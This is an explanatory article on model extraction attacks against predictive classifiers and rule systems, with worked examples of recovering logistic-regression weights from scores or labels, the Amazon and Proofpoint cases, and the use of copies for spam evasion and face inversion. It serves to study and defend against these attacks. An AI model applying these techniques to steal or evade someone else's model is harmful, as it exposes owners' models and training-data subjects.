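# Model extraction attacks on predictive machine learning models and rule-based systems

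## What model extraction is and how a copy is judged

Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its outputs. An attacker sends inputs to a model that someone else runs, records the outputs, and uses these pairs to build a second model that behaves like the original, without access to the original's files. Researchers also call this model stealing or model exfiltration, and they call the model under attack the target model. Learning theorists had studied how to reconstruct a function by querying its values before Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) made the question a practical one for companies that sell predictions. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, they copied models hosted by Amazon and BigML, which train and run models for customers. They had trained these target models in their own accounts, as stand-ins for a victim's.

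### Learned models and hand-written rules

A predictive model is a function that takes a list of values describing one case, called features, and returns a class or a number. For a loan application, the features might be income, age and type of employment. A classifier returns a class, such as "will repay" or "will default", and a regression model returns a number, such as the expected loss. Logistic regression, despite its name, is a classifier. Generative models, which produce text or images, are a different family. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) treat the two separately in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology report of the US standards agency NIST. They noted that predictive systems still accounted for most industrial applications.

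Developers train most predictive models by choosing a type of model and running an algorithm that adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the function, until the outputs fit a set of examples with known answers. A logistic regression model with d features, x, has d weights, w, and one offset, b. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results and b, and converts the sum into a probability, which serves as a confidence score, by the formula 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)). The model predicts one class if the probability is above one half and the other if it is below. The inputs for which w·x + b = 0 form the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Anyone who learns the d + 1 parameters can reproduce the model.

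Customers usually reach such a model through a prediction interface. A program sends the features to a web address and receives a class, often with a confidence score. The owner can charge for each query (an input and its answer) and keep the parameters secret. This is called black-box access, because customers can submit any input but can't inspect the model itself.

OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, part of the AI Exchange guide maintained by a community of security practitioners, divides AI into machine learning models, which have learned from data how to compute their output, and heuristic models, which people engineer from their own knowledge. A bank's rule that holds any large transfer to a new payee is a heuristic model. Both kinds turn inputs into answers, so they are hard to tell apart from outside. OWASP lists exfiltration among the threats to heuristic systems because an attacker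 can train a machine learning model on a rule system's inputs and outputs. HITRUST, which certifies organisations' information security, also names both predictive and rule-based models as targets in its guidance on *model extraction and theft*.

### Where extraction ends and other attacks begin

Published definitions of model extraction are broadly similar but differ in which attacks they cover. OWASP's *Input threats* describes an attacker who collects a model's inputs and outputs and trains a new model on them. These pairs may come from the attacker's own queries, harvested logs or intercepted traffic. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, gives a similar account in *Extract AI Model*, where the attacker uses the target's answers as labels to train a separate model offline. Read literally, both definitions exclude some of the most efficient attacks, which solve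 equations for the parameters instead of training a model. Vassilev and colleagues define extraction by the information it reveals about the model's architecture and parameters. Their definition covers equation solving but fits poorly with a copy that imitates the target's behaviour but works quite differently inside. The workable definition is the one Tramèr and colleagues used, in which an attacker with black-box access to a target f computes, by any method, a model that closely approximates f.

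Model extraction excludes theft of the model's files. An intruder who breaks into a development environment and downloads the model gets an exact copy, including its parameters, without making any queries. Ordinary computer security is the remedy for such theft.

It also excludes attacks on the hardware. In a side-channel attack, the attacker measures some physical trace of the computation. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) discusses, as a rival approach, work by Batina and co-workers, who recovered a neural network's weights by monitoring the power use of the microprocessor that ran it. In a fault attack, the attacker disturbs the computation. Wang, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *BarkBeetle*, briefly dropped the supply voltage of a Raspberry Pi board so that a decision tree, a model that sorts inputs through a series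 of yes-or-no tests, took the wrong branch. The changed answers revealed which feature each test used and at what threshold. However, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, and Vassilev and colleagues count side-channel attacks as model extraction. Anyone who takes a success rate from such a survey should therefore check whether the attacker only queried the model remotely or took physical measurements of the hardware.

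Two further attacks use the same prediction interface but target the training data. In model inversion, the attacker searches for the input that makes the model most confident in a given class. Against a face recogniser, this can produce a recognisable portrait of a person in the training set, and Tramèr and colleagues cite one such attack that took about 20,600 queries per face. In membership inference, the attacker asks whether a particular record was in the training data. That can be damaging by itself, because if the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, membership discloses the diagnosis. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, classify extraction as going from a model to another model, and inversion and membership inference as going from a model to data.

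Evasion means crafting an input so that the system makes the wrong decision about it. OWASP's example is a spammer who adds certain words to a message so that the filter lets it through. The spammer gets the message delivered but doesn't obtain a copy of the model. However, attackers often extract a model to prepare for evasion, which is one reason the quality of a copy matters.

### What the attacker knows and controls

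Reported attacks have used from a few dozen queries to more than a million. Tramèr and colleagues copied two-class logistic regressions with 41 queries on average, and Jagielski and colleagues had a large image classifier label up to about 1.3 million pictures. Much of the difference comes from the models being copied, but a good part comes from what each team allowed its attacker.

Some attacks assume that the attacker knows the target's model type. An attacker who knows that the target is a logistic regression knows the formula and only has to find its coefficients. Tramèr and colleagues mostly worked this way, aiming for a copy of the same type as the target, although some services kept the type secret. Google, for example, did not disclose its training algorithm at the time. Public information can help an attacker guess the type, since many image classifiers start from a pretrained network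 that anyone can download.

A spam filter works on features computed from an email, such as a count of each word. An attacker who can submit the features themselves makes what Tramèr and colleagues call direct queries. An attacker who can submit only emails makes indirect queries, and may not know how the system turns text into numbers. The conversion usually loses information. If the features are word counts, for example, two emails with the same words in a different order produce identical features and get identical answers.

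Attackers also differ in what they know about the distribution of the training data, meaning which inputs are common and which are rare. Jagielski and colleagues gave their attacker many realistic unlabeled images, reasoning that anyone who wants to steal a classifier has data to classify. Tramèr and colleagues assumed that their attacker knew only whatever summary statistics the service published.

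The form of the answer matters a great deal. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five levels:

- the predicted class alone, or label-only access
- the predicted class with its confidence score
- the k highest-scoring classes with their scores
- the scores of all classes
- the logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities in its last step

In a two-class task, a label alone carries at most one bit of information, while a confidence score with many decimal places can carry dozens. In 2016, the services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision scores. When Tramèr and colleagues ran their attacks without using these scores, they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

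The query budget is the number of queries an attacker can afford or is allowed to make. Google's minimum price in 2016 was $0.50 per 1,000 queries, so a 41-query attack cost about two cents. A limit on queries per user or per hour can stop an attacker long before the price does. Zhao and colleagues add computing power and time as separate constraints.

Finally, attackers differ in whether they can choose each query based on earlier answers. An attacker can solve for a logistic regression with a single batch of queries, but has to map a decision tree one query at a time, because each answer determines where to look next. At BigML, where an answer took about half a second, one attack of 4,013 queries lasted 2,088 seconds, or about 35 minutes.

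### Accuracy and fidelity

Whether a copy is good depends on what it is for. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish the goals of accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model gives the correct answer. Fidelity is the share on which the copy gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. In older work, Tramèr and colleagues use "extraction accuracy" for what is now called fidelity.

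The two measures can differ widely. Suppose that in a two-class task the target errs on 10% of inputs and the copy on 12%. With only two classes, the models give the same wrong answer whenever both err, so they disagree only when exactly one of them errs. If both err on s percent of inputs, the target errs alone on 10 − s percent and the copy errs alone on 12 − s percent. They therefore disagree on 22 − 2s percent of inputs, and fidelity is 78 + 2s percent. Since s can range from 0 to 10, fidelity lies between 78% and 98%.

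| Overlap of errors | Both right | Only target wrong | Only copy wrong | Both wrong | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 10% | 12% | 0% | 78% |
| As if by chance | 79.2% | 8.8% | 10.8% | 1.2% | 80.4% |
| Complete | 88% | 0% | 2% | 10% | 98% |

The copy is right 88% of the time in every row, so a competitor who wants a working classifier without paying for one has no reason to prefer any of them. The differences between rows matter a great deal to a spammer, who wants to find messages that the target wrongly lets through. In the first row, the copy classifies all of those messages correctly, so the spammer can't use it to find the target's mistakes. The copy in the last row reproduces every mistake. An attacker who plans membership inference also wants high fidelity, and preferably a copy that matches the confidence scores as well as the classes.

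The two goals can conflict. A copy that made no mistakes would agree with this target on only 90% of inputs. That copy would suit a thief, but the spammer would do better with a less accurate one that agreed with the target more often.

Agreement on classes also misses differences in scores. If the target gives two classes 70% and 30%, and the copy gives them 60% and 40%, they predict the same class with different scores. Tramèr and colleagues measure this difference by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the scores, which here is 0.1. Regression models have no classes to compare, so measuring their fidelity requires a distance between the predicted numbers, or a tolerance within which two numbers count as equal.

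### Agreement on which inputs?

Interpreting a fidelity figure requires knowing which inputs it was measured on. Tramèr and colleagues report two error rates, each the share of inputs on which the copy and the original disagree. Test error is measured on held-out data that resemble the training data. Uniform error is measured on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole range of every feature, and it estimates how much of the input space the copy gets wrong.

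Agreement on realistic inputs can differ from agreement on uniformly random inputs because realistic inputs make up only a small part of the input space. Loan applicants drawn uniformly at random would include 19-year-olds with forty years of work experience, and images drawn this way are random coloured pixels. Training data don't cover such cases, so the target's answers to them depend largely on chance during training, and a copy built from realistic inputs has little chance of matching them. Jagielski and colleagues measured this on small pictures of clothing. They repeatedly trained copies on the same labels from the target, varying only the random elements of training. Agreement was 93.4% on ordinary test pictures, 60.2% on uniformly random ones, and 67.1% on adversarial examples, which are pictures slightly altered to mislead the target. The figure for adversarial examples is the relevant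 one for evasion, and reporting only the 93.4% would have made the copy look better than it was.

The gap between agreement on test data and agreement on uniform inputs is not always large. When Tramèr and colleagues copied a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters, 1,112 queries gave 98.17% agreement on test data and 94.32% on uniform inputs. With 11,125 queries, the figures were 99.96% and 99.99%, so uniform agreement was slightly higher. Uniform agreement can also overstate the quality of a copy. If a fraud detector raises an alarm in just 1% of the input space, a copy that never raises an alarm agrees with it on 99% of uniform inputs but is useless because it detects no fraud. Agreement on realistic test data is misleading in the same way if the data contain few cases of fraud.

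### Functional equivalence

Functional equivalence is the most demanding of the three goals. A copy is functionally equivalent to the target if it gives the same answer on every possible input, so its fidelity is 100% no matter which inputs are used to measure it.

Even this falls short of an identical copy, which queries alone cannot produce for common kinds of neural network. Jagielski and colleagues explain that many different sets of parameters produce the same function, so no query can distinguish between them. For example, in a network whose units output zero for negative sums and the sum itself otherwise, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves every answer unchanged. So does reordering the units. Attackers who see only the predicted class face a similar limit. A logistic regression's predicted class depends only on whether w·x + b is positive,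 so doubling w and b changes the confidence scores but no class. Such an attacker could match every class and still not know the scores.

The difficulty of reaching functional equivalence depends on the target. Jagielski and colleagues proved that for some networks with one hidden layer, it takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with the width of that layer. These networks output zero except in a tiny fraction of the input space, which the attacker has to find. For inputs with 256 possible values per feature, a network 30 units wide can require on the order of 10^24 queries. The paper also proves that testing whether two networks are equivalent, when the weights of both are known, is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Vassilev and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that functionally equivalent extraction itself is NP-hard, but the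 theorem covers only the equivalence test. Both results concern worst cases, and Jagielski and colleagues also present a practical attack that recovers ordinary networks with one hidden layer.

Experiments can refute functional equivalence but seldom prove it. Tramèr and colleagues used 10,000 random inputs to estimate uniform error. If a copy matches the target on all 10,000, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. For a linear model or a decision tree, researchers who own the target can check equivalence directly by comparing the parameters or the tests in the tree. An attacker can't make this comparison and has to judge the copy by the same kind of queries that produced it.

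## Why classifiers and rule systems are copied

In the slides for their paper, Jagielski and colleagues divide the motives for copying a model into theft, which requires accuracy, and reconnaissance, which requires fidelity or functional equivalence. Theft in this sense includes copying by customers who want to stop paying and competitors who want to sell the same predictions, while reconnaissance includes copying by spammers and people looking for private training data. Researchers and journalists may also copy secret systems to check how those systems treat the people they score.

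### Avoiding fees

If a model's owner charges for each prediction, a customer can buy enough predictions to build a copy and then use the copy for free. When every query has the same price, copying saves money if the customer needs more predictions than the number of queries it takes to build the copy. Tramèr and colleagues made an exact copy of a credit-scoring decision tree on BigML with 1,150 queries, so anyone who needed more predictions than that from the tree had a financial reason to copy it.

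This calculation leaves out the attacker's own work. Suppose writing and checking the attack costs $400. At Google's 2016 minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, $400 buys 800,000 predictions, so copying a tree like this one would save money only after about 801,000 predictions. At ten cents per prediction, the break-even point would be 5,150. Customers therefore have little reason to copy a model that is cheap to use, unless they use it on a very large scale or someone else has already written the attack. Tramèr and colleagues put their attack code online, which reduces the cost for later attackers.

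The number of queries needed to copy a model depends on the model's size, not directly on how much the owner spent on training data. A logistic regression with d features takes d + 1 queries to copy, whether the owner trained it on a thousand records or a million. Among the trees that Tramèr and colleagues copied, one trained on 163,065 records took 1,788 queries and one trained on 430 records took 4,013. More data can lead a training algorithm to grow a larger tree, which would take more queries to copy.

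Model extraction is a problem for any service that trains models cheaply and expects to earn the money back from prediction fees. A user could have the service train a model on a large data set and then extract the model. Tramèr and colleagues did this on Amazon's service with a model that predicted income, trained on a data set of 48,842 people. The extraction took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents.

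A customer who copies a model to avoid fees only needs the copy to work on their own cases. But if the owner retrains the model every month, the customer has to pay for new queries each time or accept outdated answers.

### Competing with the owner

A competitor needs a copy that is accurate, but the copy doesn't have to reproduce the target's mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues attribute the appeal of copying to the high cost of data and engineers. Copying saves only part of that cost. The competitor gets labels from the target instead of paying people to produce them, but still has to find realistic inputs and train a model on them.

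The owner of a copied model may lose legal protection as well as sales. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) point out in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* that current law protects machine learning models as trade secrets, and that an owner can no longer defend a model by legal means once it has leaked.

### Preparing evasion

Secrecy matters much more for models whose inputs come from people trying to evade them, such as spam, fraud and malware detectors. Spammers, for example, rewrite their messages until they get through. If these opponents learn how a detector works, it becomes less accurate even though nobody has changed it. Tramèr and colleagues therefore consider confidentiality critical to the usefulness of such models. A hospital that published its model for finding tumours in scans might lose revenue, but the model would stay just as accurate, because patients have nothing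 to gain by misleading it.

An attacker could test altered inputs on the live detector, but the owner may be monitoring it. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) describes the advantages of working on a copy instead. The attacker can see the copy's parameters, which makes it easier to calculate which change to an input will alter the decision, and can test that change offline, where the owner can't see it.

The copy can be rough, because inputs that mislead one model often mislead another trained for the same task. Researchers call this transferability. Oliynyk and colleagues define it as the share of misleading inputs made for the copy that also mislead the target, and they credit Papernot and co-workers with first using a stolen model to make such inputs. The inputs transfer because models trained for the same task tend to have decision boundaries in similar places, so a change that pushes an input well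 past the copy's boundary will often push it past the target's too.

The attacker also needs only one success. If each message written to fool the copy had an independent 30% chance of fooling the real filter, at least one of ten would get through 97% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since messages built on the same mistake in the copy will fail together, but a spammer can still do well with a copy that a competitor would reject. A high transfer rate doesn't show that the copy would do the target's job. Many papers on this kind of attack report only transferability, so Oliynyk and colleagues excluded them from their comparison of model-stealing methods.

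### The Proofpoint email filter

In 2019, two security researchers copied part of Proofpoint's Email Protection, a commercial filter that companies use to screen incoming mail. Pearce and Landers (2019) released the code as *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* after giving a talk on the work at the DerbyCon security conference. The filter wrote its spam scores into message headers, the technical lines that most mail programs hide. Some customers' servers returned undeliverable messages with these headers still attached, so outsiders could read the scores.

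Pearce and Landers collected scored emails and trained a model to predict one of the scores. According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces MITRE's record of the case, they used what they learned from the copy to write malicious emails that the real system scored favourably and failed to stop. The case received an entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities in March 2020. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* describes the flaw as allowing attackers to build a "copy-cat" model from the scores in email headers.

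Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepted that all versions of Email Protection were affected but rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The company explained that the copied score was an interim value that the product did not use directly to block spam, and that the engine behind it was not used to detect viruses or malware. It also updated its spam rules every five minutes. It added that most customers ran a second engine that adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient, so there was no fixed model to copy from a batch of old scores.

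Proofpoint had an obvious interest in playing the flaw down, but these points limit what the case proves. A good interim score did not guarantee delivery, and an attack on a customer who used both engines would have been harder. The case still shows that outsiders could build a useful copy from scores that the company had never meant to offer them. The remedy was also easy to apply. Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail to non-existent addresses before it could bounce, and told them that they could remove the header without making the filter less effective.

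### Probing without a copy

An attacker who needs only one favourable answer may not need a model of the system. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) analysed the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which US airports had used since 1999. CAPS compared data about each passenger with a secret profile. Security staff gave extra scrutiny to the passengers who matched it best and to a few others chosen at random. The government kept the profile secret because it believed criminals could easily get around a published one.

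Passengers, however, could tell whether staff had singled them out. A terrorist group could send its members on ordinary flights, carrying nothing illegal, and find out which of them the system ignored. In model extraction terms, each flight is a query with a one-bit answer. The group needs to know only that the answer for one member is favourable and likely to stay that way, not what is in the profile or how CAPS would treat anyone else.

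Chakrabarti and Strauss compared CAPS with purely random selection, assuming that staff could search 8% of passengers thoroughly in either case. They assumed that a thorough search would catch an armed attacker 75% of the time and a standard check 25% of the time. Under random selection, the chance of arrest is 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92, or 29%. They assumed that staff using CAPS would search 6% of passengers because of the profile and 2% at random. For someone the profile never flags, the chance of arrest is then 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.98, or 26%. CAPS does better than random selection only if the profile flags the attacker more than 6% of the time, and probing lets the group choose someone it flags no more often than that.

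The difference of three percentage points depends on detection rates that Chakrabarti and Strauss chose arbitrarily, since the real ones were secret. The argument also requires a group varied enough to include someone the profile misses, and patient enough to look for that person. But the conclusion that probing helps doesn't depend on the exact figures, because a fixed rule tends to treat the same person the same way each time. The group can therefore use past answers to predict future ones, which it can't do with random searches.

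### Reaching private training data

Extraction can also be the first stage of an attack on the privacy of the people in the training data. Tramèr and colleagues experimented on a face-recognition model that told 40 people apart from photographs of 92 × 112 pixels. Earlier researchers had used model inversion to reconstruct faces from this model. Doing this through a prediction interface would take about 20,600 queries per face, or roughly 800,000 for all 40 people.

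Tramèr and colleagues first extracted a copy of the target model using 41,216 queries, a tenth of the number of unknown parameters. The copy's confidence scores differed from the target's by about 0.001 in total variation distance. They then ran the inversion on the copy, which required no further queries to the target, and the recovered faces looked the same as those from the original model. The whole attack needed about one-twentieth as many queries as inverting the target directly.

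Extraction saves queries because one extracted model can be used to recover many faces. An attacker who wanted only one of the 40 faces would need half as many queries to invert the target directly, and for two faces the numbers are almost equal. Extraction saved less time than it did queries. At 70 milliseconds per query, direct inversion of all 40 faces would take 16 hours, while extraction took about 11, including 10 to solve the equations. On those figures, extraction is faster only for an attacker who wants more than about 27 of the faces.

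Inversion depends on small changes in confidence, so the copy has to match the target's scores closely as well as its classes.

Extracting some models also reveals training data, without a separate inversion step. Kernel logistic regression makes predictions by comparing each input with stored training examples, so these examples are among the unknowns that the attacker solves for. Tramèr and colleagues extracted such a model, which stored 20 images of handwritten digits, and recovered recognisable versions of them. However, none of the prediction services they examined offered this type of model.

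MITRE rates model inversion and membership inference as "Feasible", its label for attacks that have worked in research settings. It notes that some versions of membership inference use a copy of the target.

### Auditing a secret system

Courts, police forces and lenders use risk scores that the people affected can't inspect. An imitation can give outsiders some idea of how such a score works. In *Distill-and-Compare* (2017), Tan, Caruana and colleagues examined four scores, including COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They couldn't query COMPAS, so they used records from Broward County, Florida, that the news organisation ProPublica had obtained through a public records request. The records gave each person's COMPAS score, some of their characteristics, and whether they had reoffended.

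Tan and colleagues used these records to train one model to imitate the COMPAS scores and another to predict actual reoffending. Both were transparent models that add up a separate contribution from each feature, so the researchers could plot how much a person's age, for example, added to the predicted risk. Where the two models' plots for a feature differed, COMPAS might be giving that feature more or less weight than the outcomes justified.

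The first tests of the method used scores whose workings were known. One was a simple formula for the risk that a person stopped by New York police was carrying a weapon. It gave three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in the clothing. From 126,457 records with 40 features, the imitation recovered these three weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero. The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The police had published 16 features and said that the score used eight of them. The imitation gave almost no weight to the other eight, which included race and sex.

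For COMPAS, the effect of prior offences was similar in the two models, but the effect of race was not. The imitation rated African Americans and women as higher risk, and white people as lower risk, than the recorded outcomes warranted. Tan and colleagues caution that those outcomes may reflect past discrimination against African Americans.

An audit of this kind depends on fidelity, because a copy that corrected the system's mistakes would hide them from the auditor. The COMPAS imitation had poor fidelity. Its typical error was about two points on a scale from 1 to 10, and more complex models did no better. Adding about 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98.

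Tan and colleagues suspected that the records lacked some of the information COMPAS used, and tested for this. If a missing feature influences the score and also helps predict reoffending, the two models should tend to make their largest errors on the same people. The errors were weakly but clearly correlated for COMPAS (0.10 to 0.13), while the correlation was close to zero for the other three scores. An apparent effect of race or sex in COMPAS could therefore partly be the effect of something missing from the records. An auditor with query access could change one feature at a time and see whether the score changed, but the owners of such systems seldom allow this.

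### How real the threat is

Oliynyk and colleagues counted 97 papers that introduce methods for stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of them aimed at image classifiers, but public reports of anyone using such methods against a deployed predictive system are rare. Security researchers carried out the Proofpoint attack, which MITRE classifies as an exercise. In a commercial case, Compulife sued competitors in the US that had harvested its insurance quotes in bulk.

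MITRE grades each type of attack by the evidence for it, using three levels set out in its *Updates* (2025). "Feasible" means the attack has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. In 2026, MITRE rated model extraction as "Realized". That rating covers generative as well as predictive systems, and the same catalogue describes large-scale campaigns to copy language models, so the rating isn't good evidence that criminals are copying classifiers. MITRE lists copying a model to prepare another attack as a separate entry, and rates it only as "Demonstrated".

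However, the lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety. Stealing files may leave traces of a break-in, but when someone copies a model with paid queries, the company sees only a customer buying predictions. A 1,150-query attack looks like a small customer's normal usage. Oliynyk and colleagues cite research in which practitioners express concern about model theft, but that concern doesn't show how often theft occurs.

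Another reason to expect few thefts is that a competitor can often build its own model for less. Copying and building both require realistic inputs, and in many businesses the correct answers become known in the normal course of work, as when borrowers repay or default. A model trained on these outcomes doesn't inherit the target's errors or carry the legal risk of copying. Lending Club, an online lender, published data on its own loans. Tan and colleagues used the data to train a model that, when comparing a borrower who defaulted with one who repaid, gave the defaulter the higher risk about 69% of the time. A rival could have done the same without imitating Lending Club's ratings. Copying makes more sense when correct answers are expensive to obtain, for instance because a specialist has to examine each case, and the target's owner sells its predictions cheaply.

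This argument applies only to people who want accuracy. A spammer can't learn which messages Proofpoint wrongly lets through by collecting other emails and labelling them correctly. But spammers also have an easier option than copying the filter, which is to alter messages by hand and see what gets through. MITRE rates this kind of manual trial and error as "Realized", and crafting inputs on a substitute model as "Demonstrated". PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* describes a real incident in which a commercial detector's logs contained web pages that unknown attackers had designed to fool it. Attackers do try to evade deployed detectors, but these attempts aren't evidence that they copied the detectors first.

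## Linear models, logistic regression and support vector machines

Linear models are among the easiest to copy. Like logistic regression, they base each prediction on a weighted sum of the features plus an offset. Companies still use them widely, although more complex models are often more accurate. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) note in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that banks often face restrictions on nonlinear predictors because their regulators stress transparency and documentation.

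### Turning scores into equations

An attacker who sees a logistic regression's score, p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), can reverse the formula:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b

The left-hand side is called the log-odds. The attacker can calculate it from the score and already knows x, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and offset. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them if none of the equations follows from the others.

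Suppose the target has two features, with weights w = (2, −1) and offset b = 0.5. The attacker knows none of these numbers and sends three queries.

| Query | Score returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.500 | b = 0.500 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.499 | w₁ + b = 2.499 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.500 | w₂ + b = −0.500 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ = 1.999 and w₂ = −1.000. The small error comes from rounding the scores to four decimal places.

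Queries at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) would not have worked. The third equation follows from the first two, so the attacker would learn only the sum of the two weights. Randomly chosen inputs almost never have this problem.

Three suitable queries always produce some solution, even if the target isn't a logistic regression. The attacker can test the result with a fourth query. This copy predicts a score of about 0.82 at (1, 1). If the target returns a different score, the attacker has the wrong model type or the wrong features.

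Tramèr and colleagues ran the attack on models trained on six two-class data sets. It needed 41 queries on average, ranging from 3 for models with two features to 113 for a model that classified mushrooms by 112 features. Every copy predicted the same class as its target on all tested inputs, and their scores differed by less than one part in a billion.

Linear regression is even easier to extract, because the model returns w·x + b directly and the attacker doesn't have to convert the output. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, use it as their example of a model that an attacker can recover exactly with d + 1 queries. Decision trees need a different attack, because their scores jump between values instead of varying smoothly with the input.

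### Softmax models and small neural networks

Softmax regression extends logistic regression to more than two classes. Each class i has its own weights and offset, and its score is e^(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes. Every score therefore depends on every parameter, and the equations are no longer linear.

Tramèr and colleagues solved them by optimisation. The attacker guesses the parameters, compares the resulting model's scores with the target's, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. An attacker can adapt ordinary training software for this, because developers train such models in almost the same way but fit them to correct classes instead of another model's scores.

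One target model predicted a person's race, in five classes, from the other information in Adult, the data set also used for the income model. It had 530 unknown parameters. With 265 queries, the copy agreed with the target on 99.96% of test data and 99.75% of uniformly random inputs. With 530 queries, it agreed on every input tested, and the calculation took about three seconds on a laptop.

In a softmax model, dividing one class's score by another's cancels the shared denominator, and the logarithm of the ratio is a linear function of the features. An attacker who receives exact scores for all classes can therefore reproduce every answer with d + 1 queries, which would be 106 for this model.

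A neural network with a hidden layer offers no such shortcut. The network with 2,225 unknowns that Tramèr and colleagues copied was trained on the same data, and passed the features through 20 hidden units before the softmax step. The optimisation can also get stuck at a local minimum, a set of parameters that no small adjustment improves but that doesn't match the target. Increasing the number of queries from one to two per unknown raised agreement on uniformly random inputs from 97.23% to 99.82%. Across all their multiclass data sets, Tramèr and colleagues needed 5,410 queries on average to copy networks of this kind with more than 99.9% agreement. Recovering the exact weights of deeper networks requires other methods.

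An attacker who knows the type of model needs far fewer queries. Tramèr and colleagues also copied the softmax model as if it were a neural network, using 1,000 hidden units and 5,300 queries. This copy agreed with the target on 99.5% of inputs, which is worse than the softmax copy achieved with a tenth of the queries. An attacker who is unsure of the type can collect one set of answers, fit several types of model to most of them, and keep the model that best predicts the rest.

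### The Amazon case study

A commercial service may transform a customer's inputs before passing them to the model. Amazon's service, which used logistic regression, did this in two ways by default. It one-hot encoded each categorical feature, replacing it with a yes-or-no feature for each possible value. It also divided the range of each numeric feature into bins that held equal numbers of training records, and gave each bin its own weight. An attacker who doesn't know the bin edges can't write down the equations.

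Tramèr and colleagues found the bin edges by varying one feature at a time and watching for jumps in the score. They could then encode inputs as Amazon did and solve for the weights. Amazon made this easier by accepting queries with missing features and setting the missing values to zero, so a query could isolate the weight of a single bin.

| Data set | Classes | Binning | Queries | Time | Cost |
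|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 2 | Yes | 278 | 28 s | $0.03 |
| Iris | 3 | Yes | 644 | 68 s | $0.07 |
| Digits | 10 | No | 650 | 70 s | $0.07 |
| Adult (income) | 2 | Yes | 1,485 | 149 s | $0.15 |

All four copies matched their targets on every tested input. The Circles model had only two features and would have taken three queries to copy without binning. The hidden binning raised the cost about 90-fold, to three cents. The bin edges also revealed how the values in the private training data were distributed.

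Tramèr and colleagues queried Amazon's real service at its real prices, but they had trained the target models themselves. They therefore knew the features and had chosen the settings, such as turning binning off for Digits. They still had to work out some details that Amazon had not documented, including the one-hot encoding, by guessing and checking whether the resulting copy agreed with the target. Someone attacking a stranger's model might have to guess more.

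### When the service returns only a class

A predicted class shows only which side of the decision boundary an input is on. But an input exactly on the boundary satisfies w·x + b = 0, which gives the attacker an equation in the unknown w and b. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes how to find such inputs for any linear classifier with continuous features, starting from one input in each class.

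Take the same target as before, with (1, 0) as the positive input and (−1, 2) as the negative one. The attack has four steps:

1. Change the positive input's features, one at a time, to the negative input's values until the class changes. Setting the first feature to −1 gives (−1, 0), which is negative. The first feature therefore has a non-zero weight, and the weight is positive because the larger value gave the positive class.
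2. Find where the class changes by binary search, which means testing the midpoint, keeping the half that contains the change, and repeating. The search closes in on (−0.25, 0).
3. Call the first weight 1, since multiplying all weights and the offset by the same positive number changes no class. The offset must then be 0.25. Move one unit into the negative region, to (−1.25, 0), where the total is −1.
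4. Vary each remaining feature until the class changes again. Here the second feature has to fall to −2. A change of −2 raised the total by 1, so the second weight is −0.5.

The attacker recovers weights (1, −0.5) and offset 0.25, exactly half the true values. This copy predicts the same class as the original model for every input, but its confidence scores are wrong. The attacker needs only ten more steps of binary search to locate a point on the boundary about a thousand times more precisely.

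Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average to run this attack effectively on their two-class models, 50 times as many as when the models returned scores. They compared it with adaptive retraining, in which the attacker trains a copy on a few random queries, queries the target at points near the copy's boundary, where the copy is least certain, and retrains. With this method, the copy needed 827 queries on average to agree with the target on more than 99% of tested inputs.

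These figures refer to different levels of precision, so they don't show that retraining is the better attack. Retraining did better on small query budgets, but the Lowd-Meek attack was clearly more efficient once the budget allowed a search along every feature. The Lowd-Meek attack can also approach the true boundary as closely as the attacker likes.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues later reduced the number of queries further. They pointed out that label-only extraction is the same problem as active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples to have labelled. They borrowed an active learning algorithm that takes roughly 2d·log(1/ε) queries to find a linear classifier's weights, scaled to a standard length, to within a distance ε. Most of their target models took about 900 queries each, or $0.09 at Amazon's prices.

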